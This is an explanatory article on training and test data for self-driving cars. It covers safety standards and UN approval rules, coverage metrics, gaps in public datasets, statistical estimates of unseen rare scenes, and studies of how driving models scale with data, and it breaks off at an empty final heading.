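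ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, is the international guidance on AI in the safety functions of road vehicles. Each project has to build an assurance argument, which is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the AI in the vehicle is safe enough. The guidance does not set detailed requirements for every product because uses of AI differ too much and the technology changes too fast.

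The document sets out a data lifecycle with six main stages. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) turns this lifecycle into a working framework at Qualcomm. The table uses invented examples for a robotaxi that works at night.

| Stage | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Translates the domain and the AI's safety requirements into demands on the data | Pedestrians at night, at every distance the car needs for braking |
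| Design | Plans the sources of data and the details to record | Real night drives plus simulated unlit roads, with street lighting noted |
| Implementation | Collects, generates and labels the data | Labellers draw a box around each pedestrian |
| Verification | Checks the data against the written requirements | A script counts night pedestrians in each distance band |
| Validation | Checks that the data suits its purpose | The trained model drives at night on unfamiliar streets |
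| Maintenance | Updates the data as roads and the domain change | The team adds a new type of scooter |

A dataset can pass verification and still be unsuitable, as two of Abbaspour and colleagues' sample requirements show. One sets a minimum of 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated would fail, but 10,000 annotated images of sunny mornings would meet the wording. Abbaspour and colleagues also want reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the domain, which is much harder than counting them. The other requirement limits pedestrian examples to people who are at most 70% hidden, which excludes someone just starting to step out from behind a parked van.

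ISO/PAS 8800 also lists properties that make a dataset safe to use, including completeness and representativeness. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues consider a dataset incomplete if it lacks night scenes and the car works at night. Another property is independence, which means that information must not leak from the training data into the test data. Information leaks when a team puts consecutive frames of one video into both sets, and it can also leak when both sets cover the same places. The public datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2 include some of the same locations in both. When researchers separated the training and test data by location, models that draw road maps from sensor data scored significantly lower. Leakage can hide a gap in the training data because the model is tested on streets it was trained on.

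Abbaspour and colleagues borrow methods from older branches of safety engineering to find missing requirements. In a hazard and operability study, experts apply guide words to each item on the list. For "pedestrians at night", "no" prompts them to ask whether the data has any such pedestrians, "less" whether it has too few at long range, and "wrong" whether labellers have marked some of them as signposts. This method depends on the experts' judgement. Building a fault tree means starting from a crash and working backwards to possible causes, such as too few examples of pedestrians, so somebody has to name the crash first.

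### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

A detector can work exactly as its designers intended and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Nothing has broken, so looking for faulty parts won't reveal the danger. ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards. It sorts scenarios by whether the team knows about them and whether the car is safe in them. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the standard to AI.

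| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Stopping for a pedestrian at noon | A pedestrian against a low sun, whom the detector misses in tests |
| **Unknown** | An untested scene that the car would handle well | A hazard that nobody has tested or imagined |

The aim is to shrink both unsafe groups. If the team knows about a hazard, it can change the system, add training data or restrict the domain. It must first discover unknown hazards through varied testing and monitored driving. Adding more recordings of a known hazard, such as low sun, would not address hazards the team hasn't identified.

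Engineers call a condition that sets off such a failure a triggering condition. Moustafa and colleagues define it as a region of inputs where the model's probability of error exceeds a set threshold. They accept a model's performance under a given condition if:

probability that performance ≥ target, under that condition ≥ 1 − α

With α set at 0.05, the team must be 95% sure that the model meets its target. Suppose the target is to find 95% of pedestrians in rain at dusk, and the detector finds all ten in the test data. A detector that finds only 90% of pedestrians would also find all ten about 35% of the time, so ten pedestrians are too few to show that the target is met. Moustafa and colleagues call this a data gap. If the detector found only 150 out of 200, they would call it a confirmed performance gap, and the team would have to improve the model or its training data.

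More data helps only if the model lacks examples. If heavy rain completely hides a pedestrian from the camera, training on more images like that one will not help the model detect that person.

### Scoring a dataset against a place

A car can meet conditions outside its operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to handle. The OASISS method therefore scores data against a target operational domain, the conditions the car will actually meet in its area. University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) presents the method as joint work with Wayve, a developer of self-driving software. Its example is a car that will operate in London but whose design excludes snow. Because it occasionally snows in London, OASISS still checks the training and test data for snow.

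Its first step measures completeness with yes-or-no scores. According to MATT3R's *OASISS micro parameters and the real work of safer autonomy*, a summary by a company that sells driving data, these scores apply to whole scenarios, to the values of each attribute and to fine details called micro-parameters, such as glare on the windscreen and the reflectivity of a pedestrian's clothing. A scenario that includes a traffic light can still lose a point for not specifying the light's colour as the car approaches.

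The next step compares how often each condition appears in the data with how often it occurs in the area. Suppose the area is dry 70% of the time, with light rain for 25% and heavy rain for 5%, while the dataset is 90% dry, with 9% light rain and 1% heavy rain. MATT3R recommends comparing such shares with a formula called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ × Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ × Σ q log₂(q/m)

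Here p is a condition's share in the area, q is its share in the dataset and m is the average of the two. The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the area and the dataset have no conditions in common. In this example it is 0.048, which looks close to perfect, although heavy rain's share in the dataset is only a fifth of its share in the area. Removing heavy rain and counting those scenes as dry raises the result only to 0.063. A dataset can therefore score well for representativeness while missing a condition, which the yes-or-no check would catch.

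In the last step, the developer must justify leaving any requirements unmet and give evidence that the car is still safe. Tests might show that the colour of kerb paint does not affect the model. These justifications give a regulator a list of gaps to question, which a single score would not. But the developer writes them, so their value depends on how well others can challenge them.

The order of the checks is open to debate. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a method for aircraft that tests representativeness before completeness. The order matters there because adding data to correct the frequencies changes the mix of combinations, which invalidates any earlier completeness check. A team that keeps adding recordings will have to repeat both checks.

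### What approval rules require

ISO standards are voluntary and OASISS is a research proposal, but binding rules on coverage are only now appearing. On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving, together with a matching UN Regulation, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

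UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries in the underlying agreement on July 30, 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. Canada is expected to update its vehicle standards in the coming years.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* describes the paragraphs of R185 that deal with coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it gains if manufacturers take these paragraphs seriously. A manufacturer must submit a safety case that explains the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD [operational design domain] coverage". The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations that demand prompt action, and system failures. Assessors look at simulation, test-track and road results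 together and can reject a safety case that does not reasonably cover foreseeable conditions.

No fixed percentage defines "reasonable". Metrics and targets will vary with the manufacturer's programme and domain, which leaves much to the assessor. One proposal, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, would let assessors name scenarios missing from a manufacturer's tests and request evidence on them. Official guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) appeared, with further changes due in September.

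These paragraphs concern test scenarios, not training data, so a manufacturer could win approval despite gaps in its training data if its tests showed that the car copes. It is sensible to regulate what the car does, since that affects other road users, but this approach makes the list of test scenarios more important. Regulation 185 also leaves out Level 2 driver assistance, which has its own UN rule.

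The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. Guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, includes an appendix on generating and covering scenarios.

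### What existing datasets leave out

Researchers mostly use a few of the many public driving datasets. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 647 papers since 2012 that introduced new real-world driving datasets, from nearly 50 countries, but a handful of datasets received most of the citations. The three most widely used, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, come from a few cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore.

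Yoo and colleagues then tested newer models on some of the neglected data. Alpamayo 1.5 misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users mattered most in recordings from India and from bad weather in Northern Europe. SAM3, a general model that outlines objects in images, failed on some emergency vehicles with a distinctive regional appearance. These are selected examples without failure rates, so they show that the models can fail on such data but not how often.

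The gaps are easier to measure when a requirement comes with a number. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz, in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, a 2023 paper, derived one from braking distance. A car at 130 km/h travels about 36 metres per second. If it slows by 7 metres per second every second and starts braking instantly, it needs:

36² / (2 × 7) ≈ 93 metres

A detector for motorway driving therefore has to recognise a stationary object at least 93 metres away. Half a second of delay would add 18 metres. Diviš and colleagues counted the labelled objects beyond that distance in six public datasets.

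| Dataset | Classes of object | Pedestrians beyond 93 m | Vehicles beyond 93 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Waymo Open | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lyft Level 5 | 9 | 55 | 1,574 |
| A2D2 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| nuScenes | 23 | 6 | 2,464 |
| ONCE | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, A2D2 and ONCE both include motorways but have only four such objects between them. A label like "motorway" is therefore not enough for a list of what the data must cover, because a dataset can contain hours of motorway driving and still lack what the driving function needs. The shortage is partly due to equipment, since Waymo's lidar data stopped at 75 metres. Three of the six datasets (KITTI, A2D2 and Lyft Level 5) also had no night driving, and KITTI had only sunny and cloudy weather.

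Gaps in which people appear are harder to count, because the labels often don't distinguish between kinds of people. A dataset with only four or five classes puts children, adults and wheelchair users in the same class. Nobody can tell from the labels how many children it contains, or whether a detector misses them more often than adults. A team that wants to know must add "child" and "wheelchair user" to its list of classes and pay for the extra labelling. Unusual objects are also hard to count unless somebody labels them separately, as in CODA.

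Robotaxi companies, however, train on private collections far larger than the public datasets. Some recent public releases are also broader than the older ones, such as NVIDIA's, which includes data from thousands of cities in 25 countries. The older datasets matter mainly because so much published research relies on them, including research on how well models handle unfamiliar places. Private data may have fewer gaps, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

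### What no list contains

Every method so far compares data with a description that people wrote. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that such a description depends on human understanding of how conditions vary, and that it shapes data collection, testing and validation. If the people who write it forget something, the data will probably lack it, the tests will not cover it, and coverage can still reach 100%.

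A list based on Uber's design before the Tempe crash, for example, would have had no entry for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. A list can also include the right scenario but describe it too vaguely. The entry "passing a construction site" would not have revealed PlanT 2.0's dependence on cones.

Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual order by deriving the domain from data already collected, because experts' descriptions are often incomplete. This can reveal conditions the experts forgot, but only if those conditions occurred during recording. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* concludes that a gap between the data and the domain will always remain. A developer therefore also has to argue that whatever is missing from the list of conditions adds little enough risk, which requires estimating how often new conditions still appear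 on the road.

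## Estimating how much is still missing

A team can use its recordings to estimate how often its cars will encounter scenes that nobody has thought of, even though it can't list those scenes. If new kinds of scene still turn up often in the recordings, many more are probably missing from the data.

### A million kinds of rare scene

Suppose that the roads in a car's domain can produce a million kinds of rare scene, and that a car meets each kind once in 10 billion miles on average. One kind might be a loose horse on a slip road, and another a sofa falling off a lorry in fog. Most fleets will never meet any particular one of them, but together they are common:

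1,000,000 kinds × 1 per 10,000,000,000 miles = 1 rare scene per 10,000 miles

The chance of not meeting a given kind in one mile is 1 − 1/10,000,000,000. Multiplying that number by itself once for every mile driven gives the chance that the kind is still unseen, which is very close to:

chance that a kind is still unseen = e^(−miles driven / 10 billion)

Because all the kinds are equally rare here, this is also the share of kinds that the fleet has yet to see.

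| Miles recorded | Rare scenes met | Kinds still unseen | Miles between new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10,000 | 99% | 10,100 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 90% | 11,100 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 37% | 27,200 |
| 50 billion | 5 million | 0.7% | 1.5 million |

In this example, after 10 billion miles the fleet has encountered as many rare scenes as there are kinds of rare scene. Because many of those scenes were repeats, 37% of the kinds have yet to appear, and the fleet still encounters a new kind roughly every 27,000 miles. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. At that mileage, the fleet in the example would have seen about 2% of the kinds.

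*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes the same pattern on real roads, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not be enough to overcome it. Even if engineers fixed the car's behaviour in all 632,000 kinds of situation it had met after 10 billion miles, it would still meet a new kind every 27,000 miles.

In real driving, some kinds of scene are rarer than others. The more common ones tend to appear first, so new kinds turn up quickly at the start and then more slowly as only the rarer ones remain.

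### Counting what has appeared only once

A real team does not know how many kinds exist. It can still estimate how often new ones will appear, using a method that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next rare scene is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / rare scenes observed

This works because each recorded scene can be checked against the rest. Among 1,000 recorded rare scenes, a scene would have been new to a team that had only the other 999 if, and only if, its kind appears once. If 300 kinds appear once, then 300 of the 1,000 scenes would have been new in this sense, and the next scene has about a 30% chance of being new too.

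The algebra confirms this. Let p be the chance that a rare scene belongs to a particular kind, and let n be the number of rare scenes observed. The next scene is of that kind, and new, only if all n scenes so far were of other kinds. The kind appears exactly once with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Adding up over all kinds gives:

expected chance that the next scene is new = Σ p × (1 − p)^n

expected value of the estimate = Σ p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

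The two sums differ only by one factor of (1 − p), which is almost 1 for a rare kind. On average the estimate is slightly too high, by at most 1/n.

In the worked example, the team has 10,000 rare scenes after 100 million miles. They belong to about 9,950 kinds, of which about 9,900 appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next rare scene is of a new kind is 9,900 / 10,000 = 99%. After 10 billion miles, the team has a million rare scenes and about 368,000 kinds that appear only once, so the estimate is 36.8%. With one rare scene every 10,000 miles, the team would find a new kind about every 10,000 / 0.368 ≈ 27,000 miles. Both results match the table, and the team reached them without knowing that there were a million kinds.

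The estimate is also fairly precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the mix of kinds. With 10,000 rare scenes, the typical error is therefore no more than 0.8 percentage points.

One example of a kind of scene is rarely enough to train on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the estimate to kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples. If the team wants five examples of each kind, 99.6% of rare scenes in the worked example still belong to kinds with too few after 10 billion miles.

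A high overall score can hide a model's weakness on kinds of scenes with too few training examples. Suppose that these make up 5% of all scenes, and that the model handles 90% of them correctly and 99.9% of the rest. Its overall score is 99.4%, but the 5% accounts for about 84% of its errors.

Pal and colleagues tried their measure on movement data from wearable sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, but not on driving. With a threshold of five examples, the measure was about 95% for both datasets. They take the match as a sign of a general pattern, but it is weak evidence because the figure depends on how finely they divided the data. If 275 admissions are spread over many diagnoses, most diagnoses will have few examples.

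### What the estimate assumes

Good–Turing treats each observation as an independent draw, an assumption that driving data can easily break. Suppose three cars from one fleet pass the same overturned lorry within an hour. That kind of scene now appears three times in the recordings, so it no longer counts as seen once. If every rare scene were recorded three times, no kind would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be zero however much was missing. To avoid this, the team has to count the three recordings of the lorry as one event.

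The observations must also come from ordinary driving, so the team should run the estimate on its unselected driving logs rather than on clips chosen for their difficulty.

The estimate also assumes that the same kinds of scenes keep occurring on the roads at the same rates, and that the team classifies them by a fixed scheme, but neither assumption is exactly true.

The estimate also does not account for danger, so a new style of billboard counts as much as a new way for a child to run into the road. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each kind by its risk, but a team cannot assign a weight to a kind it has never seen.

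### Measuring coverage on a real motorway

Coverage answers a different question from Good–Turing, because it measures the data against a list that already exists. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, by Erwin de Gelder and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO, defines four ways to calculate it. One uses tags, which are labels such as "truck" or "vehicle at the left side", and scenario categories, such as another car cutting in:

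tag coverage = Σ min(n, scenarios in the category with the tag) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a category, and n is the number of examples the team wants for each pairing. Suppose n is 10 and a single category has 25 scenarios with one tag and 4 with another. Each count is capped at 10 so that a surplus of one tag can't make up for a shortage of the other, which makes coverage (10 + 4) / 20 = 70%.

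De Gelder and colleagues applied their measures to highD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of over 100,000 vehicles in turn as if it were the self-driving car and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories.

| Measure | What it calculates | Result on highD |
|---|---|---|
| Tag-based | Whether each category has enough scenarios with each of 18 tags | 100% for ten examples |
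| Time-based | The share of moments that belong to at least one scenario | About 75% |
| Actor-based | The share of nearby vehicles with a main role in some scenario | 100% for vehicles up to 10 metres ahead in the same lane, lower for wider areas |
| Actor-over-time | The share of their time nearby that vehicles spend in such a role | Almost the same for vehicles ahead in the same lane, generally a bit lower elsewhere |

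The tag result depends on how many examples of each pairing count as enough. Based on the reported counts, requiring 100 examples instead of ten would lower coverage to about 97%. The scarcest pairing has only 12 examples. In it, the car changes lanes with a vehicle behind it in the next lane while a nearby vehicle moves to the right.

In the quarter of the recordings that the time-based measure counted as uncovered, either no other vehicle was present or none was doing anything on the list. This revealed a real omission in the list, and adding the category "no vehicle ahead" raised coverage from 75% to 100%. But the recordings did not change, so the increase added no driving experience.

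De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would cover 100% of the driving time but leave out important details. Software that wrongly detects scenarios can also raise the coverage score.

### How broad categories hide gaps

This effect can be large. Suppose the team in the worked example sorts its million kinds into 1,000 broad categories, such as "large object on the road", with 1,000 kinds in each. A car now meets each category once every 10 million miles on average. After 100 million miles, the average category has appeared ten times, and the team has about a 96% chance of having seen every one. If it has, coverage is 100% and the Good–Turing estimate is practically zero, although 99% of the original kinds are still missing.

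How broad a category can be depends on the model. If the model brakes equally well for a sofa and a mattress, the two can share a category. But a single category for construction sites would be too broad for PlanT 2.0, which relied on the cones.

Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues measured the effect using 1,104 hours of simulated city driving (*Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, 2023). They cut the recordings into 113,767 segments, each covering a junction or a stretch of road, and classified the same segments in several ways.

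| Features used to define the classes | Share of possible classes seen |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes, signs and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

With all the features included, 3,702 classes never appeared. Some of these gaps came from the choice of maps. For example, yield signs and heavy traffic never occurred together because the maps contained only one junction with a yield sign, on a quiet side road. A team could fill that gap by driving somewhere else, or decide that the combination is too unlikely to matter.

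Categories can be too narrow. If the team keeps dividing them, every scene eventually becomes its own kind, coverage approaches zero and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing share becomes 100%. Narrower categories also need more data. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to sort highD scenarios into categories, then simulated how many random scenarios a team would have to collect to be 95% sure of seeing every category, plus an imaginary new one that makes up one scenario in 1,000.

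Roßberg and colleagues estimated that a training set would need about 3,900 scenarios with 64 categories, 30,000 with 128 and 36,000 with 253. These figures are approximate because the full calculation needed more simulations than they could run. Their training set held 9,841 scenarios, which would be more than enough for 64 categories but only about a third of the number needed for 128. They found no reliable way to choose the right number of categories.

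### The curse of rarity

A model can learn little about a rare scene even when its training data includes one. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) calls this problem the "curse of rarity" and defines it as a situation in which the events that matter are so improbable, and involve so many variables, that most of the available data contains very little information about them.

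The rarity of dangerous events makes learning noisy because each training step uses only a batch of examples and applies the average of the changes computed from them. If a batch has 1,000 examples and one example in a million shows a dangerous event, about 99.9% of batches contain no such event. The ordinary examples push the model's parameters in various directions. These pushes may cancel out over millions of examples, but they do not cancel out within one batch, so the occasional useful signal is hard to distinguish from random variation.

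Liu and Feng put a number on the noise. They define rarity r as −log₁₀ of the probability of the rare event, so an event that makes up one example in a million has r = 6. They then compare the average change from all examples with the average when the ordinary examples count as zero:

variance using all examples ≥ 10^r × variance using only the rare events

For r = 6, the variance is at least a million times larger, and the typical random error is at least a thousand times larger. The result requires that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, and that the size of an example's effect on the model does not depend on whether the event is rare. The first condition suits training simulated traffic to challenge a car, which Liu and Feng had worked on. It fits imitation learning less well, because a model learns to follow a lane from ordinary driving.

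Training only on the rare events would reduce the noise, but someone has to decide which events those are. Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explains that the model needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn how the car avoided crashing. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while the ratios in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to 1.

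The rarity of dangerous events also makes test results noisy. If two fleets each drive 100 million miles and have the same true rate of one death per 100 million miles, each has a 37% chance of recording no deaths and a 26% chance of recording two or more. One fleet can easily look much safer than the other by luck. The problem grows as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

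People in the industry usually call this the long-tail problem, but Liu and Feng argue that the shape of the tail is not the essential difficulty. The worked example supports them because all of its kinds are equally common, so its distribution has no tail. With 100 kinds instead of a million, and each kind occurring once in a million miles, the car would still meet a rare scene every 10,000 miles, but after 100 million miles the team would have about 100 examples of each kind. Both distributions are flat, but each kind is much rarer in the original example. The shape does affect how quickly new discoveries will slow down as a fleet keeps driving.

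### Miles without a failure

Another way to deal with unseen scenes is to skip counting them and test whether the car is safe overall. If a car has a failure rate of F per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below F, a team needs enough miles for this chance to fall to 5%:

(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − F) is close to −F when F is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n miles without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n per mile.

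The rule also limits what a team can conclude when something is missing from its data. If no horse appears in 100 million recorded miles, horses could still appear as often as once every 33 million miles. The same rule explains one of Roßberg and colleagues' results. When their imaginary category made up one scenario in 100,000, they needed about 300,000 scenarios (3 / 0.00001), regardless of how many other categories there were.

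Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the distance needed to show a rate at least that low is:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles, which assumes that nobody dies. By the same method, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

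Those times are out of date. At the same speed and hours, the world's roughly 8,000 robotaxis would drive 275 million miles in about two months and 8.8 billion in about five years. But they belong to several companies and run different software, so their combined miles are not evidence about any one system. It takes far less driving to show that a system's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The human rate is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a system would need about 4 million miles without an injury.

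The target also depends on which human drivers the car has to match. In slides on road safety, Koopman (2023) lists 2019 death rates of 0.51 per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.73 in South Carolina. Showing that the car matches the Massachusetts rate would take about 590 million miles without a death, while South Carolina's would take about 170 million. The US average for urban roads, where most robotaxis drive, was 0.86, which would take about 350 million.

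The number of deaths caused by unseen scenes depends on how well the car copes with them. In the worked example, after 10 billion miles the car meets a new kind of scene every 27,000 miles, while human drivers have one death every 92 million miles. If more than about one in 3,400 of those new scenes led to a death, they alone would make the car more dangerous than human drivers. The same gap in the data would do far less harm if the car usually stopped safely when it met something strange.

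### When roads and software change

All these calculations predict future driving from past driving, but both the roads and the car change. De Gelder and colleagues mention the growing share of cycling and new forms of shared transport. Suppose that, after the fleet in the worked example has driven 10 billion miles, new vehicles and road layouts add 100,000 kinds of scene, each as rare as the existing kinds. The car now meets an unseen kind every 21,000 miles, but the Good–Turing estimate from the old recordings is still every 27,000 miles.

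A team can check for this by splitting its recordings by date. It applies Good–Turing to everything up to last month to estimate how many of this month's rare scenes will be new, then counts how many were. If the count is clearly higher than the estimate, the roads have changed, the cars have started driving somewhere different, or the team has begun sorting scenes differently.

Software changes affect the safety figures more than they affect the count of unseen scenes. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. If a fleet drives a million miles a week, gets new software every four weeks, and counts only miles on the current version, it has at most 4 million. With no failures in those miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 75 per 100 million miles, which is just low enough to show that the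 injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers. For deaths, the limit is about 70 times the human rate. Most updates probably leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so the earlier miles are still partly relevant, but the company needs other evidence to show how relevant.

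## Deciding how far more miles will help

A team that keeps finding new kinds of scene can drive more miles and train on everything its cars record, or it can seek out scenes where the model drives badly and give them a larger share of the training data. Most developers do both, so they have to decide how to split the budget between the two.

The best argument for recording more driving is that nobody has to know in advance what is missing. A large fleet records scenes that no list contains, and a model trained on enough driving may cope with scenes missing from its training data. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested this with about 30,000 hours of driving at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They sorted the recordings into 23 types of scenario and left two out of training: passing an obstacle at highway speed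 and waiting to turn. A model trained on 50,000 short recordings of the other types did worse on the missing types than on similar ones. The gap narrowed quickly as the training set grew to 2 million recordings, and the model then passed highway obstacles more accurately than it handled some types it had trained on. It had apparently combined fast driving with passing obstacles slowly, both of which were in its training data.

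The same study provides the best argument for collecting more examples of difficult maneuvers instead of recording at random. Zheng and colleagues kept the total at 2 million recordings but raised the number showing one difficult maneuver, moving from a side road to the main road on a highway, from 643 to 2,569. The model's error on that maneuver fell by 22.8%. At the maneuver's original rate in the data, random collection would have needed another 6 million recordings to supply the 1,926 extra examples. Someone still has to find such examples, and a large fleet's recordings are the obvious place to look.

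### How researchers measure the value of more data

To see what extra data is worth, researchers train a model on larger and larger datasets and fit a curve to the errors. The usual curve is:

error = floor + b × (amount of data)^(−a)

The exponent a sets how fast the error falls, b sets the scale, and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If the floor is zero, the curve is a power law, and each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage.

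Zheng and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.188 to the distance between the model's planned path and the human's. Doubling the data therefore cuts that distance by about 12%, and halving it takes about 40 times as much data.

### Waymo's study

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger dataset, with 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Its models forecast the paths of eight road users over the next 11 seconds from the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby road users, without camera images.

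Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable numbers, using seven different amounts of computing. The same amount of computing can train a large model on few examples or a small one on many, so they tried different splits and looked for the lowest error. The best model size grew with computing to the power 0.63, and the best number of examples with computing to the power 0.44. With ten times the computing, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The researchers summarise this as growing the model 1.5 times as fast as the data. A company that adds miles without enlarging its model gives up part of the benefit.

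For the same computing budget, the best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than the best language models, and they needed many more examples for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because uncommon manoeuvres take a lot of data to learn. They suggest either collecting more data or choosing training examples better, so the finding doesn't settle how far more miles will help.

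They then gave the models a route and had them drive in 30-second simulations. A run counted as a failure if the car collided, or if it drove a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as the computing used for training rose. This is the strongest published evidence that scale helps, because improvements in open-loop tests often disappear when a model's mistakes affect what happens next.

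The result comes from simulated closed-loop driving, although Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* presents it as the first sign that more data and computing can improve driving in the real world. The models also grew along with the data, so the result does not isolate the effect of miles. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of computing budgets is too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop failures. Their training error appeared to approach a floor, which could reflect how unpredictable traffic is or the limits of their dataset and simplified inputs.

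One smaller result favours large fleets. A car records the drivers around it as well as its own movements, and models trained only on those other road users still learned to forecast the Waymo car's path. Ten miles of observing others helped about as much as two or three miles of the car's own driving. All the recordings came from Waymo's cars, however, so recordings from other vehicles might help less.

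### NVIDIA's study

For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues trained a simpler model that plans a path directly from camera images. They used driving data from NVIDIA, recorded in more than ten countries, and repeatedly doubled the training set from 16 hours to 8,192. They then measured how far the model's predicted position three seconds ahead was from the human driver's. The last doubling reduced this error from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, less than 3%.

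From the fitted curve, they estimated how much more driving further improvements would take.

| Further cut in error | Extra hours of driving |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 |
| 3% | About 29,000 |
| 5% | About 273,000 |

The hours needed climb so steeply because the fitted curve levels off at about 93% of the error already reached. According to this fit, no amount of driving would cut the error by 7%. Even these estimates may be too low, because earlier fits to part of the data usually underestimated how many hours the model would need.

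But the floor depends on the model as well as the data. When Naumann and colleagues replaced their model's image-processing part with one about twice as large, the model needed about 3,000 hours of driving to match the smaller version's performance with 8,192. A team that tested only the smaller version might have concluded that more driving was nearly useless, when its model was too small to benefit.

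The extra driving also helped most where the model was already best. Keeping to a lane made up 91.8% of the data, and the model's error there was the smallest and fell fastest in relative terms. At 8,192 hours, the error was 0.88 metres when keeping to a lane, 1.54 metres when changing lanes and 1.73 metres when turning.

In closed-loop tests, the models stopped improving after only 256 hours of training data. They drove about a kilometre on average before leaving the road. These results are limited evidence against collecting more miles, because the tests covered just two simulated highway scenarios with little traffic. The models were probably drifting into positions that their training recordings don't cover, or processing the simulator's images poorly. More recordings of humans driving in the middle of the lane would not fix either problem.

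Zheng and colleagues found a more mixed pattern. Their closed-loop scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data, while those for safety and comfort rose quickly and then slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop and closed-loop results agreed better in Waymo's study. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute this to their design, which kept one simple type of model and enlarged it in step with the data. The studies also used different inputs, simulators and definitions of failure, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

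### The 10-billion-mile claim

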